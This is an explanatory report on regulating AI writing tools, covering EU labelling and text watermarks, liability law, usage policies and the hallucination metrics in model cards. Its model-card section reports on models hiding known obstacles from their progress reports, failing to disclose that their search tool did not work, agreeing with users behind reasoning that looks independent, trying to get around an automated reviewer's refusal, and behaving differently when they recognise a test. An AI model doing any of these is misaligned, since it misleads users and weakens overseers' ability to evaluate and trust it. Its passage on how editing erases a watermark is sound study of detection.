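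To help companies comply, the Commission published a final code of practice on 10 June 2026. The code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), but companies must still meet the legal duties. In *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance. Companies that sign it have to use more than one kind of mark. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes a layered approach that includes digitally signed metadata, which is information attached to a file. Metadata is little use for an essay because it is lost when someone copies the text into another document, so the mark has to be in the words themselves.

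A product developer can't leave all of this to its supplier. Anthropic's watermark (a hidden pattern in the choice of words) carries over when another company's product uses a supported Claude model, but Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* tells such companies to assess for themselves what Article 50 requires of them. Friedman (2026), in *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling*, warns designers that the sparkle icons many products use for AI features aren't enough as a visible label.

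The duty to disclose falls on whoever publishes the text. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude's text* explains that the duty applies to text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless the text has had genuine, documented human review and someone has legal responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper that meets both conditions need not tell readers that a chatbot wrote its report on school start times. The duty also doesn't cover a student's essay or a private email.

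This exception makes sense if the editor catches the model's errors, but journal editors and reviewers often miss invented references. An editor could read a text carefully for sense, satisfy the exception, and still publish an invented citation with no label to make readers suspicious. Developers could help by recording which sources the editor opened, which would also document the review.

### How a text watermark works and what editing does to it

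A model often has several good choices for the next word. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Ordinarily, a random number determines which word is chosen. With a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine it instead. The choices still look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether they fit the pattern.

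Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. A simplified version shows the principle. The software draws two candidates for the next word, using the model's own probabilities. The key and the preceding words give each possible word a score of 0 or 1, as if by the toss of a coin. The candidate with the higher score goes into the text, and a tie is settled at random. In text written without the key, the average score will be about 0.5. In watermarked text, it will be

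½ + ¼ × (the chance that the two draws are different words)

If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, the draws differ half the time, and the average rises to 0.625. Neither word becomes more common overall, because the key favours each of them equally often.

The difference becomes detectable in longer text. If every word in a 20-word passage were such a choice, the total score would typically be about 12.5. Unmarked text would score 13 or more about 13% of the time by chance, so the result would prove nothing. A 200-word passage with the same average would score about 125, which unmarked text would reach less than once in 3,000 attempts. The real system gets a stronger signal because it plays many rounds for each word, but real text also contains many words that leave little choice. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), the EU code's drafters set a threshold of 200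 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Co-chair Kalina Bontcheva said that watermarking harms quality only in texts shorter than that.

Editing weakens the signal quickly. If each score depends on the word itself and the four before it, changing one word scrambles five scores. Ten scattered changes to the 200-word passage would scramble about 50 scores and lower the expected total from 125 to about 119, which unmarked text reaches roughly once in 200 to 250 attempts. Changing every fifth word would leave nothing to detect. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove its watermark completely, but a full rewrite will.

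The formula also implies that a watermark is weakest where the next word is most predictable. If the model gives one word a 99% probability, two draws will almost never differ, and the average score stays at about 0.505. Anthropic gives the example of Newton's *Principia*, where the next word can only be "Mathematica". The model can predict every word of a memorised passage with similar confidence, so copied text will carry almost no watermark, although it is where a writer most needs a warning.

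Proofread text carries little of the watermark either, because most of the words are the writer's own. A translation by Claude is fully marked, even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chose every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press office could put an AI signature on a human draft just by having it translated or cleaned up. Anthropic acknowledges that the watermark doesn't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. A teacher who treated the watermark as proof of cheating could punish a student who wrote an essay in Polish and had Claude translate it.

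A missing watermark proves even less, because the text may come from another company's model, which would use a different key, or from an older Claude model. With several older models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, the watermark may also fail if a product developer changes the settings that control how varied the wording is. Most readers can't run the test because Anthropic offers its detector only in a private preview to regulators, journalists, educational organisations and some others, though it plans to widen access. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* fairly describes the scheme as narrower than much of the coverage suggested.

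### Product liability in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product and treats its developer as the manufacturer. A court deciding whether a product is defective considers how people could reasonably be expected to use it. A company can't escape liability through its terms of service.

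This sounds like a powerful remedy for someone who relied on an invented citation, but the directive compensates only certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health
- damage to property, other than the product itself or property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes

Most losses from a false citation fall outside the kinds of damage the directive lists. A lawyer may have to pay a penalty, a student may fail a course, and a scholar may find her name on a paper she never wrote. The directive covers purely financial losses only if they follow from one of the listed kinds of damage. It doesn't cover plagiarism or a student's failure to develop skills either. Only individuals can claim, so a company such as Wolf River Electric, which says it lost customers over a false AI summary, couldn't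 claim at all.

A successful claim is easiest to imagine in medicine. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and cites a trial that never took place, and a user who trusts the citation becomes ill. The directive covers this kind of injury, but the claim could still fail because the preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the older directive on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

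OpenAI or Google could argue that a chatbot's answer is information too. A claimant could reply that the software is a product and that the defect is in the software, which generates the text itself, unlike a newspaper's printing press. The claimant's argument seems better, at least for a tool sold as a source of reliable references, but no court has settled the question under the new directive.

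People with other kinds of loss have to rely on national law, such as contract, negligence or defamation, and often have to prove fault. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Unfair and deceptive practices in the US

US product liability is mostly state law, and courts also tend to reject claims for purely financial loss. The main federal rule for a consumer product is the ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", which the FTC enforces. The ban can cover losses that the EU directive leaves out, because it isn't limited to injury or damaged property.

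A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. For writing tools, the risk lies mostly in marketing. A company that advertises "verified citations" needs to have verified them, and if its software only checks that a title exists, it should say so. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The agency said testing showed 53% accuracy on general text, little better than chance. Developers that make no claims about accuracy face much less risk under this part of the rule, so it encourages them to promise little as well as to test more.

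The FTC can find a practice unfair regardless of what the company claims, but it has to show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. For an invented reference, the dispute would probably be over whether the user could have avoided the harm. A company would say that anyone can look up a title. The FTC could answer that many users don't, that the company knows this, and that checking references against a database would cost the company little. That answer is stronger when a real source doesn't support the claim it is cited for, because the user can detect the problem only by reading the source.

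Since the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, developers have less reason to expect the agency to act over what customers might do with a general-purpose tool. But the law has not changed, and the agency's priorities can change with its leadership. Consumers can't sue under the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices, so they have to use state consumer-protection laws, which differ in what a person must prove and how much they can recover.

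## What usage policies forbid and whom they hold responsible

Whatever the law requires, everyone who opens an account with an AI writing tool agrees to the developer's own rules. The usage policy lists prohibited uses, and the terms of service determine who bears the loss when the output is wrong.

### Rules on plagiarism and misattribution

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, apply to individuals and businesses. Its *Terms of Use* (2026) add rules for individuals outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone from a student using the Claude app to a company building a product on the model. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) applies to any Google product that refers to it. Microsoft's terms for its consumer Copilot chatbot (2025) include a code of conduct, but Microsoft 365 Copilot apps generally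 have separate terms. Grammarly's users agree to Superhuman's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025).

| Company | Plagiarism and academic dishonesty | Passing AI text off as human writing | Using another person's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans academic dishonesty | Bans representing output as human-generated when it was not | Bans impersonation, and any use of a likeness without consent that could confuse authenticity |
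| Anthropic | Bans plagiarism and submitting AI-assisted work "without proper permission or attribution" | Bans impersonation and fake personas that mislead audiences about who produced something | Bans impersonating real people to attribute content to them falsely |
| Google | Only a general ban on violating others' rights, including intellectual property | Bans claiming, in order to deceive, that a human alone created the content | Bans undisclosed impersonation of the living or the dead, in order to deceive |
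| Microsoft | Only a general ban on infringing others' rights | Only a general ban on deceiving people | Bans content used to impersonate others |
| Superhuman | Bans engaging in or promoting academic dishonesty | Bans deceiving anyone into thinking that a human created AI content | Bans impersonating any person |

An earlier version of Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* also barred users from presenting generated content as "original work". A student who handed in a lightly edited Gemini essay would clearly have broken that rule. She would break the current rule only if Google treated handing in the essay as a claim that she alone had written it.

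Anthropic has moved the other way. Under its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), users could not "plagiarize or engage in other forms of academic dishonesty". The current clause covers AI-assisted work of any kind, so it could apply to a consultant's report as well as an essay. It is also harder to interpret, because it doesn't specify whether attribution is enough without permission, or the reverse. A student who admits to using Claude in an exam that forbids it, for example, has given attribution but had no permission. Anthropic also doesn't define "proper" permission or attribution, which in practice leaves the standard to the school, employer or journal.

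Read literally, the clause could also apply to someone who did nothing dishonest. If Claude reproduces a memorised sentence from a newspaper and a student submits it without knowing, many universities would call the result plagiarism, and the student would have broken Anthropic's policy. Anthropic also forbids users to disseminate "false or misleading information" about medical or scientific issues, and a researcher who unknowingly publishes an invented medical reference has arguably done so. That rule appears under the heading of disinformation, so Anthropic probably had deliberate falsehoods in mind.

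All of these rules bind the customer. Superhuman forbade its users to impersonate anyone from October 2025, but its own Expert Review feature put real people's names on AI-written comments until March 2026. A product developer that built the same feature on an OpenAI model might break OpenAI's rule on likenesses. But OpenAI's examples of a likeness are a photorealistic image and a voice, and the developer could argue that the word "inspired" prevented any confusion.

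### Who answers for accuracy

OpenAI, Microsoft and Superhuman all decline to promise that their tools' output, and therefore any reference in it, will be accurate. They ask the user to check it.

OpenAI's version of this request has become firmer. In March 2023, OpenAI (2023) told users that they "should" evaluate the accuracy of output as appropriate for their use. The current terms use "must" and require the check before anyone uses or shares the text. They also tell users not to rely on output as "a sole source of truth or factual information". OpenAI's *Services Agreement*, which covers business customers, makes the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating accuracy.

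A company that builds a writing tool on an OpenAI model therefore takes on that responsibility, and usually passes it to its own users. Superhuman's *Terms of Service* (2025) give no warranty of factual accuracy and put the risk of copyright claims on the user. JetBrains' *Grazie Terms of Service*, which cover its writing assistant, make users responsible for confirming that suggestions are accurate and suitable. Meta has product developers acknowledge that output from its Llama models may be inaccurate, in a clause quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. This usually leaves the writer responsible, despite knowing less than the developer of the model or the tool about where the model tends to fail.

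In its October 2025 terms, Microsoft described Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only" and told people not to rely on it for important advice. After the sentence drew ridicule, Microsoft confirmed that the wording needed updating, according to ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms*. Under the same terms, users should check information before acting on it and are "solely responsible" if they publish or share what Copilot writes.

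The terms also limit how much a user can recover. OpenAI caps its liability at $100 or what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is more, and Superhuman has a similar cap. Someone paying OpenAI $20 a month could recover at most $240, less than a tenth of the median $3,000 that US lawyers have had to pay over AI errors in court filings. These limits apply only as far as the law allows, and under the EU's new product liability rules a company can't use its terms to escape liability. The limits also don't normally bind people who never agreed to them, such as a scholar whose name appears on an invented paper.

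OpenAI accepts one risk for its business customers. Under its *Service terms* (2026), it will cover claims that output infringes someone's intellectual property, such as a copyright claim over a copied passage. The customer loses this protection if it "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant citation, filtering or safety features, so product developers have a financial reason to leave them on.

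The protection has large gaps for writing tools. It doesn't apply to infringing output that the customer has modified or combined with products from elsewhere, and most writers edit a draft before they use it. It also doesn't cover false citations, or plagiarism that infringes no copyright. But developers can make other limited promises with conditions attached, as this one does. A company could promise that every reference in a draft has a matching record in a named database, and pay a fixed sum when one doesn't. This would be much easier to keep than a promise that everything in the draft is true.

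### Duties on companies that build tools

Model developers ask more of their customers when a tool gives advice that could seriously affect someone's life. Anthropic's rules for "high-risk" uses apply to a tool that advises an individual on a legal matter or prepares legal documents for them to sign or file. Someone with relevant training or experience, and a licence if the law requires one, must review the text before the individual receives it. This reviewer must have the authority to change the text and remains responsible for its accuracy. The company offering the tool must also tell the individual that AI was involved, but it need not name Claude.

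A competent reviewer who followed this rule would look up every case in a draft. But the rule requires disclosure only to the person who receives the advice, not to the judge who reads the filing. The rule is also hard to apply to someone who drafts her own motion in the Claude app, because there is no company between her and the model to hire a reviewer. People who represent themselves account for most of the cases in Charlotin's database.

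Anthropic exempts general information, such as what a law says. It also exempts explanations of advice a qualified person has already given, as long as the explanation adds no new recommendation. This is a better boundary than the blanket refusal proposed after Nippon Life sued OpenAI, because a chatbot could freely explain a lawyer's letter but would need a qualified person's review before advising the client to fire the lawyer.

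The 2023 version applied only to businesses that gave consumers legal, medical or financial advice. The current list also includes education, where a qualified person must review a tool's decisions about whether a student has committed academic misconduct. A company that sells schools an AI detector built on Claude could not let the software alone make that decision.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* notes that Anthropic had made a similar change that August. The version now in force bans "building or offering AI tools that provide others with" such advice, and forbids claims that the AI itself holds professional credentials. The new wording puts the duty more clearly on product developers and makes clear that people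 who ask ChatGPT about their own legal problems aren't breaking the rule. The rule doesn't bind OpenAI, although people also ask ChatGPT for legal advice.

OpenAI separately requires human review before a tool automates high-stakes actions, including submissions, in areas such as law and education. An agent that drafts a court document and files it by itself would break this rule, but one that leaves the filing to a person probably would not.

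Anyone who uses Superhuman's services to provide legal, medical or financial advice must follow any legal requirements for professional review and disclosure. Superhuman also requires "appropriate human oversight" but, unlike Anthropic, doesn't itself require a qualified person to review the advice before anyone receives it. According to ConductAtlas, Meta makes product developers responsible for any labelling of AI content that the law requires. None of these companies requires a qualified person to check the references in a journal article, a student's essay or a company report, because their rules on professional review cover advice and decisions that affect individuals.

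### From approving apps to monitoring their use

OpenAI once controlled writing tools much more directly. According to the changelog in its usage policies, it clarified in February 2021 that developers could not build generators of tweets or Instagram posts, and in March 2021 it added detailed requirements for particular kinds of application. In January 2022 it simplified its guidelines for copywriting and for writing or editing articles.

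Until 25 October 2022, developers had to submit their applications to OpenAI for review and wait for approval before launching them. From that date, they still had to submit an application but could launch it straight away if it complied with the policies. On 9 November, OpenAI stopped requiring registration and said it would look for violations with "a combination of automated and manual methods". ChatGPT came out three weeks later. In February 2023, OpenAI merged its rules on applications and content into one set of usage policies, and in October 2025 it adopted a single set for all its products.

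The current policies contain no rules specifically for writing tools. OpenAI requires prior approval for services that resell direct access to its models, but an application doesn't need approval just because it uses a model to run its features. A company can therefore add a button that inserts references into a draft without showing it to OpenAI first.

Review before launch is suited to finding faults in a tool's design, such as Expert Review's use of real names. Monitoring is less likely to detect such faults, because each request to Expert Review would have looked like an ordinary request for comments on a draft. It is better suited to detecting misuse that emerges later, such as an account that generates thousands of product reviews.

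The old system would have been hard to maintain as the number of applications grew, and nothing in the changelog suggests that reviewers ever tested an application's references. A company could bring back part of the system at lower cost by reviewing only features with known problems, such as automatic citations or the use of real people's names.

### Enforcing a ban on plagiarism

A student with an essay due, a teacher preparing a model answer and a parent writing to the school board might all send a chatbot the same request for 800 words on school start times. Only the student is likely to break a rule against academic dishonesty, and even that depends on what their teacher allows.

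Universities differ on which uses of AI they forbid. The University of Birmingham's *Using Grammarly responsibly within your academic work* says that, under the university's code of practice, rewriting to improve a student's research arguments "may be deemed to be plagiarism", whether a person or an AI does it. The University of Notre Dame's *Policy Update* (2024) warns students that using AI suggestions without attribution can be academic dishonesty, so citing the AI would be part of the remedy. A writing tool can't follow both policies with one global setting.

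Guessing at users' motives would produce many false accusations. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 requests for an essay come from students who are cheating, and software flags 90% of those requests but also 10% of the rest. It would flag 45 requests from cheating students and 95 from other users, so about two-thirds of its accusations would be false.

Developers describe their enforcement in general terms. Anthropic has a team that monitors for violations and may warn, limit, suspend or ban a user. Superhuman uses "algorithmic decision-making" to monitor and enforce its policy. Google combines automated systems with human review and usually restricts accounts only after repeated violations, according to the help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. The page's examples include fraud and attempts to get around safety protections but not plagiarism. None of these companies explains how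 it would recognise a plagiarised essay.

For developers who use Gemini through its programming interface, Google keeps prompts and output for 55 days to detect violations, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*. An essay written early in a term could be marked after that, so a university's complaint might come too late for Google to check the records.

OpenAI's advice to teachers suggests that the company doesn't expect to enforce its ban on academic dishonesty itself. *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?* says that students' undisclosed use of AI may violate OpenAI's terms, but it doesn't mention the ban, and the only examples it gives are the rules on age and parental permission. It also advises against relying on AI detectors. One that OpenAI tried to train labelled Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence as AI-generated.

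OpenAI suggests that teachers ask students to share their ChatGPT conversations. The teacher, who set the assignment and knows its rules, can then see how the student used ChatGPT. A student can still leave out the conversation in which ChatGPT wrote the essay, so the practice is more useful for teaching honest students than for catching cheating.

University at Buffalo's *Grammarly's New AI Tools* describes a Grammarly feature that searches a named instructor's public profiles, such as LinkedIn and Google Scholar, and suggests changes to make a submission more appealing to that grader. A company that offers this feature can hardly claim not to know that the text is an assignment. When the student names the instructor, the company could ask what that instructor allows, and switch off rewriting if the instructor allows no AI help.

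A developer can also limit what the tool does, without knowing why anyone is using it. An undated handout from Texas A&M University-Kingsville tells students that Grammarly "will not compose long-form text if prompted". This limit stops the tool from writing whole essays for students who cheat, but it also inconveniences everyone with a legitimate reason to want a long draft. A ban in a usage policy doesn't inconvenience honest users, but it prevents much less cheating. In practice, it may mainly let the company close an account after someone else has proved the misconduct.

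### Who should prevent the error

Courts and publishing platforms hold the author accountable, with good reason. Judges fine lawyers who file invented cases, and arXiv bans researchers who submit invented references. The author knows what the document is for and which claims matter most, and can open a source before relying on it. Readers also need someone to answer for the text, and the author's name is on it. If authors could blame the software, they would have less reason to check its output.

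The opposing argument is that checking references takes less work for developers than for writers. A developer can add a database lookup once, and every later draft benefits, whereas writers have to repeat the check for each reference. Many writers skip it, and some can't do it at all, since a person without a lawyer may have no access to a legal database. The Stanford essay on the ChatGPT case takes this side when it asks whether a company could have reduced a foreseeable risk by choosing a reasonable alternative design.

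These positions conflict less than they seem to. A judge who fines a lawyer is ruling on what the lawyer owed the court, usually without having heard anything about how the tool was built. The harder disagreement is over whether checks by the developer would make writers careless enough to cancel the benefit of the checks.

Adding a safeguard seems unlikely to let more invented references reach readers, even if it makes writers check less. Suppose a tool invents 20,000 references a month, and writers check 60% of those and remove them. The other 8,000 end up in finished documents. If the developer adds a lookup that removes 90% of the invented references, only 2,000 would reach readers even if every writer stopped checking, a quarter as many as before.

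The lookup could also cause writers to miss other citation errors. Suppose the tool also produces 50,000 citations a month to real works that don't support the claim, and writers catch one in five by reading the source. If half of those writers stopped reading because they saw a "verified" tick beside each reference, another 5,000 unsupported citations would get through. That would offset most of the benefit of keeping out 6,000 invented ones. A developer could reduce this risk by labelling the result precisely, for example "record found, source not checked against your claim".

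The writer should be responsible for plagiarism that comes from using more help than a school or editor permits, because the developer has never seen the agreement between them. The developer is better placed to deal with text copied from the model's training data, since the writer has no way to recognise it.

Product developers are also becoming able to do more of the checking themselves. In June 2026, Superhuman announced that it had agreed to buy GPTZero, whose software checks for AI text, hallucinations and plagiarism. It said customers would soon be able to use the software in its AI assistant. Superhuman's terms of October 2025 put all the risk of using AI output on the user. Those terms will be harder to defend if the company can detect a false reference in a customer's draft but leaves the check off or charges extra for it.

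## What model cards measure and leave out

A product developer that checks its tool's output needs to know which errors the underlying model makes, and the model card is the obvious place to look. Google DeepMind hopes its cards will help companies that build on its Gemini model, according to the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025).

Model cards can arrive late. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, although it had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish its models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. Google said it had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming", but a week later it still had not published one.

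The newest cards are long but mostly cover other dangers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with the seven points the company considers most important for safety. They cover cyberattacks, attempts to get around the model's safeguards, and whether the model follows its instructions, but not hallucination. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 begins its summary with weapons, AI research and hacking.

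### How a hallucination score is built

In September 2026, OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Two months later, Artificial Analysis reported 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The 59% is a share of only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, so the two rates can't be compared directly.

A score also depends on the choice of questions, whether the model can search the web, who grades the answers, and whether the grader counts individual wrong claims or answers with at least one error. The last choice can change the result severalfold. OpenAI published the GPT-5.2 card in December 2025 as *Update to GPT-5 System Card*. For this card, according to a summary by Aigazine, an AI grader with web access checked responses to thousands of prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations.

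| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Aigazine describes the improvement as "roughly 30 to 40 percent". The same table supports a reduction of 21%, 27%, 34% or 47%, depending on which column is used and which earlier model is the baseline.

The two columns differ because a response contains several claims, and each one is another chance of an error. If errors are independent and all of them count as major, the GPT-5.2 figures imply about seven claims per response. A writer who asks for a report gets many more. At an error rate of 0.8%, the chance that a report with 60 claims contains at least one error is

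1 − (1 − 0.008)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.38

or 38%. The true share is probably lower because errors tend to cluster, as they do in published papers. If they came in groups of three, they would affect about 16% of reports. Either figure gives a product developer a better idea of what customers will experience than 0.8% does.

A model can also make fewer of its responses contain errors by writing less. At the same 0.8% error rate per claim, cutting a response from seven claims to four lowers the chance of an error from 5.5% to 3.2%. This could matter for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra. OpenAI reports that it makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, but also that its answers on one health test were about 45% shorter. OpenAI adjusts its health scores for length but doesn't mention doing the same for hallucination.

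An error rate averaged over all claims can hide a high error rate for references. If one claim in 100 is a reference and the model gets 30% of its references wrong, these errors add only 0.3 percentage points to the overall rate. A model with an overall error rate of 0.8% could therefore still be very unreliable for citations.

Graders also make mistakes, and these matter more as models improve. Suppose a grader checks 1,000 claims, of which eight are wrong. It catches six of them but also rejects 1% of the correct claims, or about ten, so it reports an error rate of 1.6%. If the next model makes half as many errors, the same grader will catch three and still reject about ten correct claims. It will report 1.3%, which makes a large improvement look small. AI graders may be especially weak at checking references. The models Xu and colleagues tested did this poorly, though newer models may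 do better.

### Testing on conversations that users flagged

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. It measured how often the new model's responses contained any error and how often they repeated the reported one. The second measure covers only the reported error, so a model that replaced one invented title with another would pass it.

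OpenAI reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the reported ones. The difference was largest at the settings that give the model the least time to reason, which is promising for writing tools because they often have to respond quickly. The card gives the error rates only in a chart.

OpenAI deliberately chose conversations that were likely to produce errors. It warns that error rates will be much higher than in ordinary use, so a product developer can't use them to estimate how many errors its customers will see. Hard cases are more useful for comparing models, because two good models may get nearly everything right on an easy test and appear equal.

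But choosing cases in which older models failed also favours the new one. If two equally accurate models fail on different questions, the one whose failures were used to choose the test questions will score lower. OpenAI accepts this point elsewhere in the card, saying that low scores for older models are "expected" on attacks designed to defeat them. It doesn't say how many of the flagged conversations came from GPT-5.6 Sol, so it's unclear how much of Astra's lead is due to this selection.

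The test also contains only errors that users noticed and reported. Like a survey, it misses invented references that nobody looked up, so it may include too few of the errors that harm writers most.

OpenAI kept the test in the later *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which makes changes within the GPT-6 family easier to follow. But neither of the test's two measures counts individual claims, so readers can't compare Astra's results with the 0.8% reported for GPT-5.2.

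### Scores that are hard to compare

OpenAI changed its published hallucination rate for Astra twice around the model's launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement. The rate was 4.2% on the afternoon of 3 September, 2% by 5:20 p.m., and 4.2% again by the next evening. The published rate for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back to 12.2%.

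OpenAI told Fortune that most tests vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. It said it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimate. This explanation is reasonable for a score of 60%, but when the rate is 4.2%, a few points is as large as the rate itself. Astra was clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol in both versions of the announcement, but its error rate was about a third of the older model's in one and about a fifth in the other.

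Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits the number of test items. That number would help readers judge whether chance could explain the change. With 300 questions, a measured rate of 4.2% would have a margin of error of about 2.3 points, so 2% would be just within it. With 5,000 questions, the margin would be about 0.6 points, too small for chance to explain the difference. Both models' rates fell and rose together, which suggests a change in the set-up more than random variation.

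Reuel and Hardy also said that a company can rerun a test under different conditions very quickly, and that higher scores help its marketing. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the AI company Snorkel AI, was less suspicious. He said the model, its settings and the grading are typically still changing in the last days before a launch. He would like companies to explain what has changed whenever they revise a score, which would answer much of the criticism with little effort.

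Scores can also change within a single card. OpenAI slightly updated some of its tests on 22 September and reran them. One test measures whether a model tries to get around a refusal by an automated reviewer. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate on it was 5% in the original section and 7.3% in the update. OpenAI warns readers not to compare its scores directly with those in earlier cards, because the questions, graders and policies change.

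Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* also makes comparison difficult, because it presents automated safety results as percentage-point changes from an earlier model. An improvement of two points could mean a fall from 40% to 38%, or from 3% to 1%. The company refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for the testing method and acceptable uses.

Another criticism is that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic has an investigator look for this using tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43% of the automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the evidence linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour. The problem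 extends to the models ordinary users have, since Claude Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and found signs of test awareness in up to half of its samples. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction, partly because of this awareness. These results don't show that a model invents fewer references during a test. But test awareness is less likely when a test looks like an ordinary customer's request, and product developers have plenty of such requests.

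### Citations, copying and flattery

The table lists the parts of the GPT-6 Astra card closest to the concerns about writing tools. It is based on the section headings in OpenAI's table of contents, so "no section" means that a concern has no section of its own, though OpenAI may still mention it elsewhere in the card.

| Concern | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | Conversations in which users had flagged an error | Fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol; rates in a chart |
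| Invented references | Whether the model admits that its search tool isn't working | Astra failed to in 1.6% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 77.8% |
| Copied text | No section | None |
| Misattribution | No section | None |
| Flattery of the user | Whether a reader of the model's reasoning can tell that a hint changed its answer | Harder to tell than with GPT-5.6 Sol in a test about patients' opinions |
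| Over-reliance | Emotional reliance in long simulated conversations | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol |

The search test is the most useful of these for citations. OpenAI gives the model a task that would normally need a web search, but makes the search tool unavailable. It then counts how often the model fails to mention this in its final message. A model is most likely to invent references when it answers from memory without disclosing that it couldn't search. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose this 77.8% of the time, so a writer would usually not have known that the search had failed.

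Passing the test doesn't guarantee that the references are real. A model could report that its search failed and then list five articles that don't exist, much as ChatGPT, in the Walters case, summarised a lawsuit it couldn't access.

The results also show how unstable the comparisons are. In the original section, OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was ten times Astra's. An appendix added later in September gives rates of 77.8% for Sol and 1.6% for Astra, a ratio of nearly 49. The updated test may explain the difference. Astra did far better in both versions, but neither ratio is very informative without the underlying failure rates.

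A writer may also want to know whether a tool will report the problems it runs into. If a user asks for ten sources and the tool finds only six good ones, it should say so. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", and its summary reports a regression. Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the two new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work. A product developer that switches to a newer model can therefore get a more capable tool that is less likely to report what it couldn't do.

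OpenAI's description of Astra's training data gives little help in judging whether the model will copy text. It says the company filtered the data, partly to reduce personal information, but not whether it removed repeated passages to limit memorisation. A company that builds a writing tool on Astra would have to run its own tests for copying.

Anthropic gives more attention to flattery. It reports in the summary of its Claude Sonnet 5 card that hallucination and sycophancy are both "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6. This comparison helps customers decide whether to upgrade, but it doesn't show how often the model will praise a weak argument. Anthropic also says that Sonnet 5 is less aligned overall than its more capable recent models.

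In OpenAI's card, the closest evidence is in a chapter on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning. In one set of tests, researchers make a controlled change to a question, such as adding a hint, and check whether a second model can tell that the change influenced the answer. In one test, "Health Queries: Patient Opinion", the change shifted Astra's answers, but its written reasoning contained what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". If the change was to add the patient's own opinion, as the name suggests, Astra moved towards the user's view and gave other reasons for doing so. Its final answers acknowledged the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A writer who asks whether a study supports their argument could get the same kind of agreement, with reasons that make it look independent.

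Anthropic also tests political balance, and found Opus 5.5 slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Opus 5. But even if a model passes this test, a product developer's instructions to it could accidentally introduce the kind of bias that Williams-Ceci and colleagues introduced deliberately.

### Over-reliance since GPT-4

OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 discussed over-reliance at length in its own section. OpenAI expected the risk to grow as models improved, because errors would become harder to spot and users would have less reason to look for them. It also warned that people who depended on the model might lose important skills or fail to develop new ones.

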